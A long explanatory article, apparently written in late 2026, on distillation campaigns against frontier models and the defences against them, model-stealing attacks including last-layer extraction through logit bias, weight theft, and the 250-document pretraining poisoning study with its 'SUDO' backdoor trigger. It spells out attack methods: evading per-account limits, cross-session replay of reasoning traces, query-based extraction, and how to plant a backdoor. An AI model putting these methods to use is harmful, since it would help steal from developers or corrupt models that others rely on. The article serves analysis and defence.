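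On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory under the title *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development.

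Two days later came Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on misuse of Claude over the previous eight months. It contained much larger numbers than the February post. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives them by company:

| Company | Exchanges, February post | Exchanges, September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million (May to July 2026) |
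| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million (May to July 2026) |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million (14 days in July 2026) |
| Zhipu | not named | over 3.4 million (June to July 2026) |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | named, among seven companies |

The other two of the seven were Xiaomi and SenseTime. The four figures in the right-hand column add up to about 190 million, more than eleven times the February total.

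Some of this traffic must have been easy to spot from the number of exchanges per account. At its peak, Alibaba's operation made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from about 3,500 accounts. If all the accounts were active, each one averaged a request about every 100 seconds, day and night. A separate Moonshot operation sent about 300,000 requests over ten days from 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six a day per account, which is too few for any limit on individual usage to catch.

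Those 300,000 requests came from Moonshot's own customers. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot secretly forwarded some questions for its Kimi models to Claude and showed the customers Claude's answers as if Kimi had written them. DeepSeek allegedly did something similar with users who reached its models through third-party programming tools. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) adds that both companies allegedly used the answers as training data, and that some of the conversations contained sensitive information. Real customers give a distiller a free supply of varied and realistic prompts. Their requests also look like ordinary use because real users wrote them.

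### What outsiders can check

Anthropic says it attributed the February campaigns "with high confidence" using IP addresses, request metadata, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers. For Moonshot, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff, and for MiniMax, the timing matched the company's public product roadmap. In the Alibaba case, all the accounts used the same fixed prompt to elicit Claude's reasoning, as Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) explains.

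A shared prompt is good evidence that one group ran all the accounts, but it doesn't show which group. Identifying the group depends on addresses, payment records and metadata, which the public knows only from Anthropic's description. MiniMax's release dates are public, but they are weak evidence because many companies release models in any given month. The number of exchanges is also hard to verify, because resellers mixed the traffic and someone had to decide which requests belonged to a campaign.

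A better public test seems possible. Many of the accused companies let anyone download their models' weights, and Anthropic has the exact answers it sent to the suspicious accounts. Anthropic could use the matched comparison from the previous section to check whether a Chinese model assigns higher probabilities to those answers than to similar Claude answers that the accounts never received. Each answer would provide only weak evidence, but Anthropic could combine millions of them. Outsiders could repeat the test if Anthropic released a sample of the answers, but Anthropic would first have to remove private information, and anyone could then train on the sample.

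The joint advisory offers a different opportunity, because its dates and model names can be compared with public release dates. The agencies write that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled twelve US models to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. At least eight of the twelve came out after that, so they can't have contributed to the original versions. DeepSeek did publish several updates under the V3 and R1 names, and the agencies may have meant those:

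| US model on the agencies' list | Released | First DeepSeek update that could plausibly have used it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3, March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 | R1, May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | August 2025 | V3.2, experimental version, September 2025 |
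| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | end of September 2025 | V3.2, final version, December 2025 |

The list is possible if later versions count, but it still doesn't fit the stated period. Nobody outside their developers could have distilled GPT-5, Opus 4.1 or Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025, because none of them was on sale yet. Either the campaign lasted longer than the agencies say or some of the models don't belong on the list.

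The agencies also call DeepSeek's training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. The figure comes from DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on V3, which states that it excludes earlier research and experiments. The agencies' criticism can only apply to data that DeepSeek gathered before that report, perhaps from GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A smaller oddity is that the list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away under a licence that allows almost any use.

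The part of the advisory on who did what contains assertions and lists of models but no underlying data, and the only details an outsider can check are inconsistent with each other. DeepSeek may still be guilty, and the agencies may well have classified evidence that they can't publish.

### How much training data 16 million exchanges would yield

The scale of the campaigns is easier to judge in tokens than in exchanges. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimated 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. For comparison, the worked examples that he and his colleagues used to fine-tune Olmo 3 contained about 20 billion tokens.

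His assumption is reasonable for total traffic but probably too high for usable training text. In a programming session, the customer's software resends the earlier conversation with each new request, so the same words are counted many times. The student also imitates only the teacher's answers, not the prompts, and a careful distiller discards many of those answers. The table below shows three cases. The low case assumes answers of 1,000 tokens and the middle case 5,000 tokens, with the distiller keeping half in both. The high case uses Lambert's upper figure and assumes the distiller keeps everything. The February total, 16.55 million, is the sum of Anthropic's three figures.

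| Case | Usable tokens per exchange | February campaigns | Compared with Olmo 3's set | Alibaba, May to July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 500 | 8 billion | 0.4 times | 76 billion |
| Middle | 2,500 | 41 billion | 2 times | 380 billion |
| High | 25,000 | 414 billion | 21 times | 3.8 trillion |

Even the low case would give a developer a substantial fine-tuning set. The high case, 414 billion tokens, is less than 4% of the 11 trillion that a large model might need for pre-training. The February campaigns could therefore have given a student model new skills, but its developer would have had to build a capable model first.

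Anthropic said in October that it had turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges alone would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. Lambert's range therefore looks about right for traffic, which includes the prompts.

### The case against the accusers

PC Gamer reported in April that China's embassy had called the White House's claims "pure slander". Zhipu didn't immediately respond when Reuters asked it about Anthropic's accusations in October.

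Lambert accepts that the campaigns happened but doubts they explain the quality of Chinese models. He considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible, probably the work of a small team unknown to most of the company. The Moonshot and MiniMax campaigns were large enough to help, although more data from a better teacher doesn't reliably make a better student. Researchers have often seen a student get worse after training on a particular teacher's answers, and nobody can fully predict when this will happen.

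Lambert's most important argument is about reinforcement learning, which the best models now depend on. A model learns from the scores on its own attempts, and another model's attempts are no substitute. Generating the attempts also takes most of the computing. A developer therefore needs its own chips and engineering for this stage, and Lambert judges from the Chinese companies' published research that they are very good at it. He concludes that Anthropic's concern is fair, but that distillation isn't a crucial factor in what these companies can do.

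That is hard to reconcile with the agencies' "critical core", and the public evidence fits Lambert's view better. But he was writing in February, and DeepSeek's alleged traffic has since risen from 150,000 exchanges in total to 12.1 million in two weeks, which a small team is unlikely to have done unnoticed. The argument about reinforcement learning is also incomplete, because a teacher can write the tasks and score the attempts even if the student has to make them. If Anthropic's description is correct, DeepSeek tried this by using Claude as a grader.

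Anthropic also has a policy interest here, since it supports US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Rapid progress by Chinese companies looks like evidence that the restrictions don't work, but Anthropic argued in its February post that much of this progress came from American models. It added that distilling on this scale also takes advanced chips. Lambert, however, thinks the restrictions give companies a reason to distil, because paying to use another company's model is an easy way to get more computing power when they can't buy enough chips.

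Many people find it hard to sympathise with the American companies making these accusations, because the companies trained their own models on books, songs and websites without the owners' permission. Some of those owners are now in court over it, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case about books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Distillation differs in that the distiller breaks a contract and uses false identities, while someone who copies a public website may do neither. But the companies have mainly defended their own training by arguing that learning from a work is different from copying it, and a distiller could say the same about Claude's answers.

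Trade-secret law gives the American companies limited help. It protects information that its owner has tried to keep secret, but as LawAI explains, anyone with an account can see a model's ordinary answers. A company has a stronger claim if the distiller used networks of fake accounts to learn more than a normal customer could, or used jailbreaks to expose hidden text, though LawAI considers even this claim difficult to argue. Members of Congress have proposed legislation that specifically targets extracting abilities from closed models.

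### Anthropic's defences

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reported "early evidence" that new methods had reduced the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. The methods mainly protect reasoning traces.

One of them controls where a trace can go. Models behind an API generally keep no memory between requests, so the customer's software sends the conversation back each time. The model may need its earlier reasoning to continue a task, so the software also sends back a protected copy of the trace that the customer can't read. But a copyist could move that copy into a different conversation and get a model to reveal the trace there. Anthropic accused Moonshot of an attack of this general kind, which it called cross-session replay.

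KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* describes Anthropic's new restrictions. API accounts created since 31 August can no longer edit certain parts of the earlier conversation when they use Claude Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5. Older models, which are easier to trick, can't read traces from the newer ones. With Sonnet 5.5, a trace works only for the organisation whose request produced it.

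Anthropic also trained a two-stage classifier to recognise attempts to extract the reasoning. It has said little publicly about the design, but it has described a two-stage system that it built against other kinds of misuse. That system screens all traffic with a check of the model's internal activity, which takes very little compute, and sends only suspicious exchanges to a slower and more capable classifier. Using two stages can produce far fewer false positives than using the first alone. If the first stage wrongly flags 2% of legitimate requests and the second wrongly confirms 4% of those, the combined false-positive rate is 0.02 × 0.04, or 0.08%. But an attack that gets past the first check never reaches the better classifier.

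The third defence is to ban or restrict accounts. Anthropic looks for similar wording, payment methods and timing across accounts, and says it has banned tens of thousands of them, sometimes within two hours. Users who keep trying get lower usage limits. Since 24 September they also pay for some of the requests that Anthropic blocks, which makes it expensive to try thousands of variations.

The 90 to 99% reduction comes from Anthropic's own measurements. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes the company as saying distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. Anthropic can only count tokens from extraction it recognises, so the figures probably leave out any method its detectors miss. Distillers may also have moved elsewhere. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable 5, found that the safeguards were spoiling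 its results, and switched to an older Claude model and one from another company. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 still became the most capable openly downloadable model for cyberattacks, according to CAISSI, a US government testing centre.

If a 90% reduction applied evenly to a campaign of Alibaba's size, the reasoning from about 15 million exchanges would still get out, nearly as much as the whole February total. A 99% reduction would leave 1.5 million. Final answers aren't covered in the same way, and in programming they include the code and the commands that the model ran, which were what MiniMax wanted. Anthropic also admits that it hasn't yet faced a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around the new defences, and it expects attackers and defenders to keep adapting to each other for a long time.

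The defenses also affect legitimate customers. Some developers had to update their software to work with the new rules on traces. Anthropic gives the false-positive rate as below 0.1%, so up to one legitimate request in a thousand may fail, and the customer may now be charged for it. Classifier errors tend to fall on the same people, in this case those with an honest reason to ask a model about its reasoning, such as researchers who study it. For them, the blocks are more disruptive than they would be if the errors were spread evenly.

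### Giving suspected distillers worse answers

The three agencies recommend that companies go beyond blocking suspected distillers and "subtly alter responses" to them so that the data is less useful. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the options: shortening the reasoning, reaching the same correct answer by different routes, varying the style, or switching the customer to a weaker model without telling them. Once a company has confirmed that a customer is distilling, it can also alter the answers themselves without notice.

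Secretly degrading a distiller's answers has an advantage over blocking its account, because a blocked distiller knows immediately that it was detected and can change its methods and open another account. If the answers only get slightly worse, it may spend months training on them. But the agencies note that the Chinese companies already run quality checks to detect countermeasures. Programs that don't work and wrong answers to mathematics problems are easy to filter out. Altered answers would do the most damage where quality is hard to check, as in legal analysis or medical advice, and a wrong answer in those areas would also do the most harm to an innocent customer.

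Quietly weakening answers to suspected distillers would also affect innocent customers, because distillers are rare. If one account in 1,000 belongs to a distiller, a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1% flags about as many legitimate accounts as guilty ones. Customers can complain when a request is blocked, but they would pay for a quietly weakened answer and rely on it. Testers would be especially likely to be flagged, because running a benchmark means sending thousands of similar prompts in quick succession, and the weakened answers would make their published scores wrong.

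Shortening the reasoning for a suspected account is fairly easy to defend, since the answers can stay correct. Giving deliberately wrong answers is much harder to defend, even when the company is sure who holds the account, because the person asking the question may be someone else. If Moonshot and DeepSeek did forward their customers' questions to Claude, an American company that gave wrong answers to suspected accounts could misinform a Kimi user who had no part in the distillation.

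## Taking a model's weights: calculation from its answers and theft from servers

Distillation produces a model that behaves like the original but has different weights. To get the original weights, an attacker has to calculate them from the model's answers or copy the file that holds them. An attacker can calculate a simple model's weights exactly from a few dozen answers. Researchers have recovered only the last layer of a large commercial language model this way, so an attacker who wants the other layers has to copy the file.

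### Solving for the weights of a small model

By 2016, companies including Amazon, Google and Microsoft offered machine learning models as an online service. A customer might submit a loan applicant's details and receive a prediction with a confidence value, such as 73.1%. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that customers could use these confidence values to reconstruct the model.

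The easiest target is logistic regression, a common method for yes-or-no predictions. The model multiplies each of its $d$ inputs by a weight, adds up the results and a constant $\beta$, and converts the total into a probability:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + \beta)}}$$

Anyone can reverse the conversion. If the service returns the probability $p$, then

$$w \cdot x + \beta = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

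The attacker chose $x$ and can see $p$, so only the $d$ weights and $\beta$ are unknown. Each answer gives one linear equation in these $d+1$ unknowns, so $d+1$ answers are enough to find them, provided that none of the equations follows from the others.

Suppose the model has two inputs. The attacker sends (0, 0) and gets 26.9%, which converts to −1, so $\beta$ is −1. Sending (1, 0) returns 73.1%, which converts to +1, so the first weight must be 2. Sending (0, 1) returns 18.2%, which converts to −1.5, so the second weight is −0.5. The attacker now has the whole model and can calculate that (3, 2) would score 98.2% without paying for another query.

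Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average to copy their logistic regressions, and 113 at most. The copies agreed with the originals on every input they tested. At Google's minimum price of 50 cents per 1,000 queries, each copy would have cost less than ten cents. The price depends on the number of inputs and not on the amount of training data, so a model trained on millions of records is no more expensive to copy than one trained on a few hundred. On Amazon's live service, it took 650 queries and 70 seconds to copy a model that recognised handwritten digits. (The researchers attacked models that they had trained themselves, in their own accounts.)

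A neural network's equations aren't linear, so the attacker has to search for weights that fit the answers. For a small network with 2,225 unknowns, 11,125 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on 99.96% of the test data. Returning only the prediction, without the confidence value, is a partial defence. Attackers could still make copies that agreed more than 99% of the time, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries.

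A copy of a model can also reduce the number of queries that other attacks need to send to the original. Reconstructing the faces of all 40 people in a face-recognition model's training data would have taken about 800,000 queries to the original. The researchers instead copied the model with 41,216 queries and ran the reconstruction on the copy.

### The last layer of a language model

Nobody can solve for billions of weights like this, but a language model's final step is much simpler than the rest. By that point the model has turned the prompt $p$ into a list of $h$ numbers, the hidden vector $g(p)$. It multiplies this vector by a matrix $W$, which has one row for each of the $l$ tokens in its vocabulary:

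$$z = W \, g(p)$$

The result $z$ holds one score, or logit, for every token, and the model converts the scores into probabilities. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) based the attack in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* on the shape of $W$, which is much taller than it is wide. Meta's original Llama models, for example, had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens but hidden vectors of between 4,096 and 8,192 numbers, so the 32,000 scores couldn't vary independently.

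A model with four tokens and a hidden vector of two numbers shows how this helps the attacker. The attacker sends three prompts and sees only the scores:

| Prompt | Hidden vector (secret) | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| B | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| C | (5, 5) | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

The scores for C are twice the scores for A plus the scores for B. The scores for any further prompt will also be a mixture of those for A and B, so the attacker can infer that the hidden vector has two numbers. With a real model, the attacker collects thousands of answers and counts how many aren't mixtures of the others. That count, the rank of the matrix of answers, stops rising at $h$.

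Real scores contain rounding errors, so the mixtures never fit perfectly. The researchers used singular value decomposition, which measures how much a matrix varies in each independent direction, and looked for a sudden drop in that variation. The drop came at 2,047 for the open model Pythia-1.4B, which has a hidden width of 2,048.

The answers also reveal the layer itself. Writing the scores for A and B as two columns gives

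$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 \\ 2 & 1 \\ 3 & 4 \\ 0 & 5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The attacker has the matrix on the left, which equals the true $W$ multiplied by an unknown matrix $G$, here made up of the two hidden vectors. The attacker has therefore recovered the last layer up to a change of coordinates. This change preserves relationships between tokens. For example, the third row is the sum of the first two in both versions. More queries can't identify $G$, because a model with last layer $WG$ and hidden vectors $G^{-1}g(p)$ would give the same scores for every prompt.

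### What the attack cost and how the companies responded

Commercial APIs didn't return every token's score. At the start of 2024, OpenAI's API returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens. It also let customers add a number, called a logit bias, to the scores of tokens they chose, for example to discourage a particular word. A large bias $B$ could push an unlikely token $i$ into the top five. The attacker could then compare its log-probability $y_i$ with that of a reference token $R$:

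$$z_R - z_i = y_R - y_i + B$$

Each query revealed four of these differences. To find the width $h$, an attacker needs slightly more than $h$ scores for each of slightly more than $h$ prompts, which takes about $h^2/4$ queries. For a width of 2,048, that is about a million very short queries.

OpenAI gave the researchers permission to attack five of its models:

| Model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole last layer |
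|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5. The recovered layers of ada and babbage were typically off by 0.0005 and 0.0007 per weight after being aligned with the real layers, compared with about 0.02 for random weights. The researchers then deleted the data.

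OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues don't specify the changes, but they discuss the options. A company could add noise to the scores, or pad the last layer with fake dimensions so that the model looks wider than it is. It could also refuse to combine a logit bias with log-probabilities in one query, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. The attack still works, because the attacker can raise a token's bias until the model picks that token, and the bias needed reveals the difference in scores. Removing the logit bias would stop this method, but some customers have legitimate uses for it.

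### Why the calculation stops at the last layer

The last layer is a small part of the model. In the largest original Llama, it would hold about 262 million weights (32,000 × 8,192), or 0.4% of the total of 65 billion. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of stealing it, although the width roughly indicates a model's overall size.

The attack depends on the last layer only multiplying and adding. Earlier layers also apply nonlinear functions, for which the output of a sum generally isn't the sum of the outputs. An attacker who has the last layer can work out the hidden vector for any prompt, though in different coordinates from the model's. But all the earlier layers together produce that vector, and it doesn't show what each one contributed. Researchers had previously extracted several layers from small networks by changing the inputs very slightly and observing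 the outputs. A language model's inputs are tokens, which can't be changed by such small amounts.

*The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) examines what else the method might reveal. Language models normalise the hidden vector before the last layer, which places the vectors on a sphere and the scores on an ellipsoid. Carlini and colleagues had already shown that fitting the ellipsoid narrows the unknown $G$ to a rotation or reflection. The newer paper also looks for traces of the layer below. If part of that layer passes information through a small number of values, the hidden vectors lie on a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it. An attacker can detect this and learn the size of the bottleneck, but not its weights.

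### Guarding a file that is always in use

No one has publicly confirmed a theft of the complete weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time). The closest cases are leaks. In March 2023, somebody posted the weights of Meta's first Llama models online about a week after Meta started sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2024, an employee of a Mistral customer leaked a compressed copy of an older Mistral model. Other thefts may have gone unnoticed or undisclosed, since copying weights leaves the original file in place and a government that stole them would have little reason to announce it.

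Weights are hard to guard because a company that sells access to a model must keep a copy in the memory of every group of chips that runs it, often in several data centres. Encryption protects the file on disk and in transit, but the chips normally have to decrypt the weights to calculate with them. Engineers and researchers also need some access to the weights to do their jobs.

The file of weights is large, so defenders can slow a theft by limiting outbound traffic. At two bytes each, 520 billion weights take up 1.04 terabytes, which a thief could send out in 14 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. At 10 megabits per second, the same transfer would take 9.6 days. Customers might not notice the lower limit, because text needs little bandwidth. At about four bytes per token, sending 100,000 tokens a second takes only 3.2 megabits per second. Anthropic said in May 2025 that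 it had started limiting outbound traffic from the systems that hold its weights.

These limits mainly give security staff more time to notice the theft. Compressing each weight to four bits would reduce the 9.6 days to 2.4, with some loss of model quality. A thief could also use several connections at once, or carry the weights out on a drive.

RAND, an American research institute, published the best-known study of the problem. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues describe 38 ways to steal weights. Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI’s Brain*, a law firm's summary, explains that they fall into nine categories, beginning with running unauthorised code and compromising existing credentials. Others include physical access, attacks through suppliers, and recruiting or pressuring staff. The security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the study, notes in *Securing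 AI Model Weights* that it also estimates how feasible each method is for different kinds of attacker. Nevo and colleagues then define five security levels according to the attackers that a company could probably stop:

| Security level | Attackers it should probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
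| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations |

A company at SL3 may therefore be well protected against criminals and still lose its weights to a determined government. Public statements give only a rough idea of where the laboratories stand in 2026. Anthropic's 2025 measures were meant to stop criminals and other non-state groups but not the most capable states, so they would fall around the middle of this scale. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) says the measures for the lower levels are close to practices that most frontier developers "might already be implementing", but this is a guess about the industry that nobody has audited.

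The 2026 study extends the five levels to algorithmic insights, meaning the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better. RAND lists 44 ways to steal them. Algorithmic insights are harder to protect than weights because they are spread across source code, documents, experiments and people's heads. A short conversation can reveal one, so limiting outbound data does little to prevent this kind of theft.

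### What Linwei Ding took from Google

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and had access to confidential information about its AI supercomputers. The case against him concerned the design of those computers, not the weights of any model. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* gives the US Justice Department's description of the stolen trade secrets:

- Google's own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units, and the systems built around them
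- its systems based on graphics processors
- the software that lets the chips communicate and carry out tasks
- the software that coordinates thousands of chips as a single supercomputer for training and running models
- the SmartNIC, a custom network card

According to prosecutors, Ding uploaded the material to a personal Google Cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. The 2024 indictment alleged that he copied text from Google's files into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid detection. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left Google, he downloaded the material to his own computer.

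Published counts of what he took vary. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* gives the prosecutors' figure of more than 500 files, while a 2025 indictment raised it to over 1,000. NDTV Profit mentions trial evidence about more than 2,000 pages. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026), citing Reuters, puts the total at about 14,000 pages, of which 105 contained trade secrets. Some of the difference arises because some sources count files and others count pages, but that doesn't explain why the two page counts differ.

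While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up called Rongshu. In 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, to develop systems for training large models. In one of its documents, the company proposed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform. Prosecutors also said that while Ding was in China, he had an intern use his Google badge to make it appear that he was at the office.

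His lawyers argued that many Google employees and contractors could read the documents, and that nobody had shown he made commercial use of them. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out part of the conviction on 20 August because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, when he took the files, that the Chinese government would benefit. The trade-secret convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison. The standard range was zero to six months, which the judge considered too low for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property".

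Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department sanctioned his business network, which consists of five Chinese entities, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026).

### The breach at Mercor

AI laboratories also share valuable information with suppliers. Mercor, a start-up valued at $10 billion, recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for customers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. WIRED's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach* (2026) explains that laboratories usually keep such data secret because competitors can use it to learn how the laboratories train their models.

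The attackers reached Mercor through two other pieces of software. A criminal group called TeamPCP compromised Trivy, a free security scanner. LiteLLM, a free tool that connects applications to many companies' models, ran the compromised scanner automatically. This allowed TeamPCP to put malicious code into two versions of LiteLLM in March 2026, which collected passwords and access keys from the systems that installed them. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports that the code was gone within hours of its discovery. But removing malicious code doesn't cancel the keys it has already stolen. In Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), the company told its experts that an intruder had access to some of its systems from 24 to 30 March and downloaded data, including personal information. (The notice calls LiteLLM a "code scanning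 tool", apparently confusing it with Trivy.)

Mercor, a training-data supplier, has confirmed a theft, but it's less clear how much training data the thieves got. A group using the name of Lapsus$, an older extortion gang, claimed to have up to four terabytes, including source code, a database and a large amount of video. It published samples, among them two videos that appeared to show contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. OpenAI said in April that it was investigating how its proprietary training data might have been exposed, and that the incident didn't affect its users' data.

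Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports that Mercor later said the breach had a limited impact on customer data because many customers work on their own platforms. The word "limited" suggests that the thieves did get some of that data. Mercor said it had shared specific findings with each customer, but the public still doesn't know which datasets were involved. In April, WIRED considered it unclear whether the data would help a competitor much. A complete dataset could be more useful than answers collected by distillation, because it would contain the examples that a laboratory had paid experts to write.

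Meta paused its work with Mercor after the breach and later ended it. Mercor was one of many victims. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* cites the security firm CloudSEK's count of more than 2,500 organisations whose credentials the attackers collected, including Amazon Web Services, Cisco and Samsung. The stolen credentials included keys to cloud systems and AI services. Nearly five months after the attack, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont tested some of them and found they still worked, although the organisation concerned said it had replaced them.

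## Corrupting training data: the 250-document poisoning experiment

Unlike copying a model's weights, data poisoning changes the original model. The attacker may never need access to the developer's servers, because so much training text comes from the public web.

Some attackers only want to make a model worse, for example by feeding a spam filter thousands of wrongly labelled emails. Others want the model to produce particular outputs. The ITPro article *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* calls these nontargeted and targeted attacks. The developer will probably notice a nontargeted attack, since the model does badly in ordinary tests. A backdoor is the hardest targeted attack to notice, because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. If the trigger is an odd string of characters, no ordinary test will contain it.

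Until 2025, researchers usually assumed that an attacker poisoning pre-training data controlled a fixed percentage of it, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so this assumption implied that they were harder to attack. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a paper from a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government research body) and the Alan Turing Institute.

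### Training 72 models on poisoned text

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common estimate of the best ratio for a fixed amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text. In each case, they mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text at random positions. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times.

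Every poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger, the word "SUDO" in angle brackets, and then 400 to 900 random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. An attacker could stop such a model from working with certain web pages by putting the trigger on them. The researchers chose gibberish mainly because they could measure it during pre-training. Testing whether a model writes insecure code in response to a trigger, for example, usually requires fine-tuning it to write code first.

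They measured the gibberish by its perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. For an output of $n$ tokens,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln q(y_t \mid y_{<t})\right)$$

where $q$ is the probability of each token given the text before it. If every token had a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50. The researchers gave each model 300 excerpts of ordinary text, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the outputs. An increase of more than 50 meant that the text had visibly fallen apart.

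With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed at every size. The number needed wasn't exactly constant, though, and the smallest model was, if anything, the hardest to poison. In Anthropic's published charts, the increase with 250 documents was about 240 for the smallest model and 400 or more for the others. The smallest model also learned the backdoor last, about three quarters of the way through training, after seeing nearly 190 poisoned documents. The other sizes started to respond after about 110 to 150.

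### A fixed count and a shrinking percentage

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The table compares that with the 0.1% that earlier work assumed:

| Model size | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to reach 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 24,000 |
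| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

If an attacker needs to poison a percentage of the training data, the largest models are the best protected, because even 0.1% of an 11-trillion-token dataset would be about 6.5 million documents. But if the attacker only needs a fixed number of documents, 250 could work against a model of any size, and the attacker doesn't have to know how big the next model will be. A developer who crawls more of the web is also more likely to pick up the poisoned documents.

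Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the dilution. The trigger's rarity probably also helps the attacker. It almost never occurs in clean text, so adding more clean text gives the model very few examples of what should normally follow it.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained a different backdoor into a half-trained Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights, making it switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, even when they varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%. The model needed more poisoned examples when the researchers packed many into the same training step, perhaps because it has to adjust its weights on poisoned text a certain number of separate times.

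This last result may weaken one of Anthropic's arguments for publishing. Anthropic wrote that the finding helps attackers less than it seems, because their main difficulty was always getting any text into the dataset, and anyone who could place one page could make it longer. But if the model must encounter the poison on separate occasions, one very long page may not replace 250 short ones.

### How far the result carries

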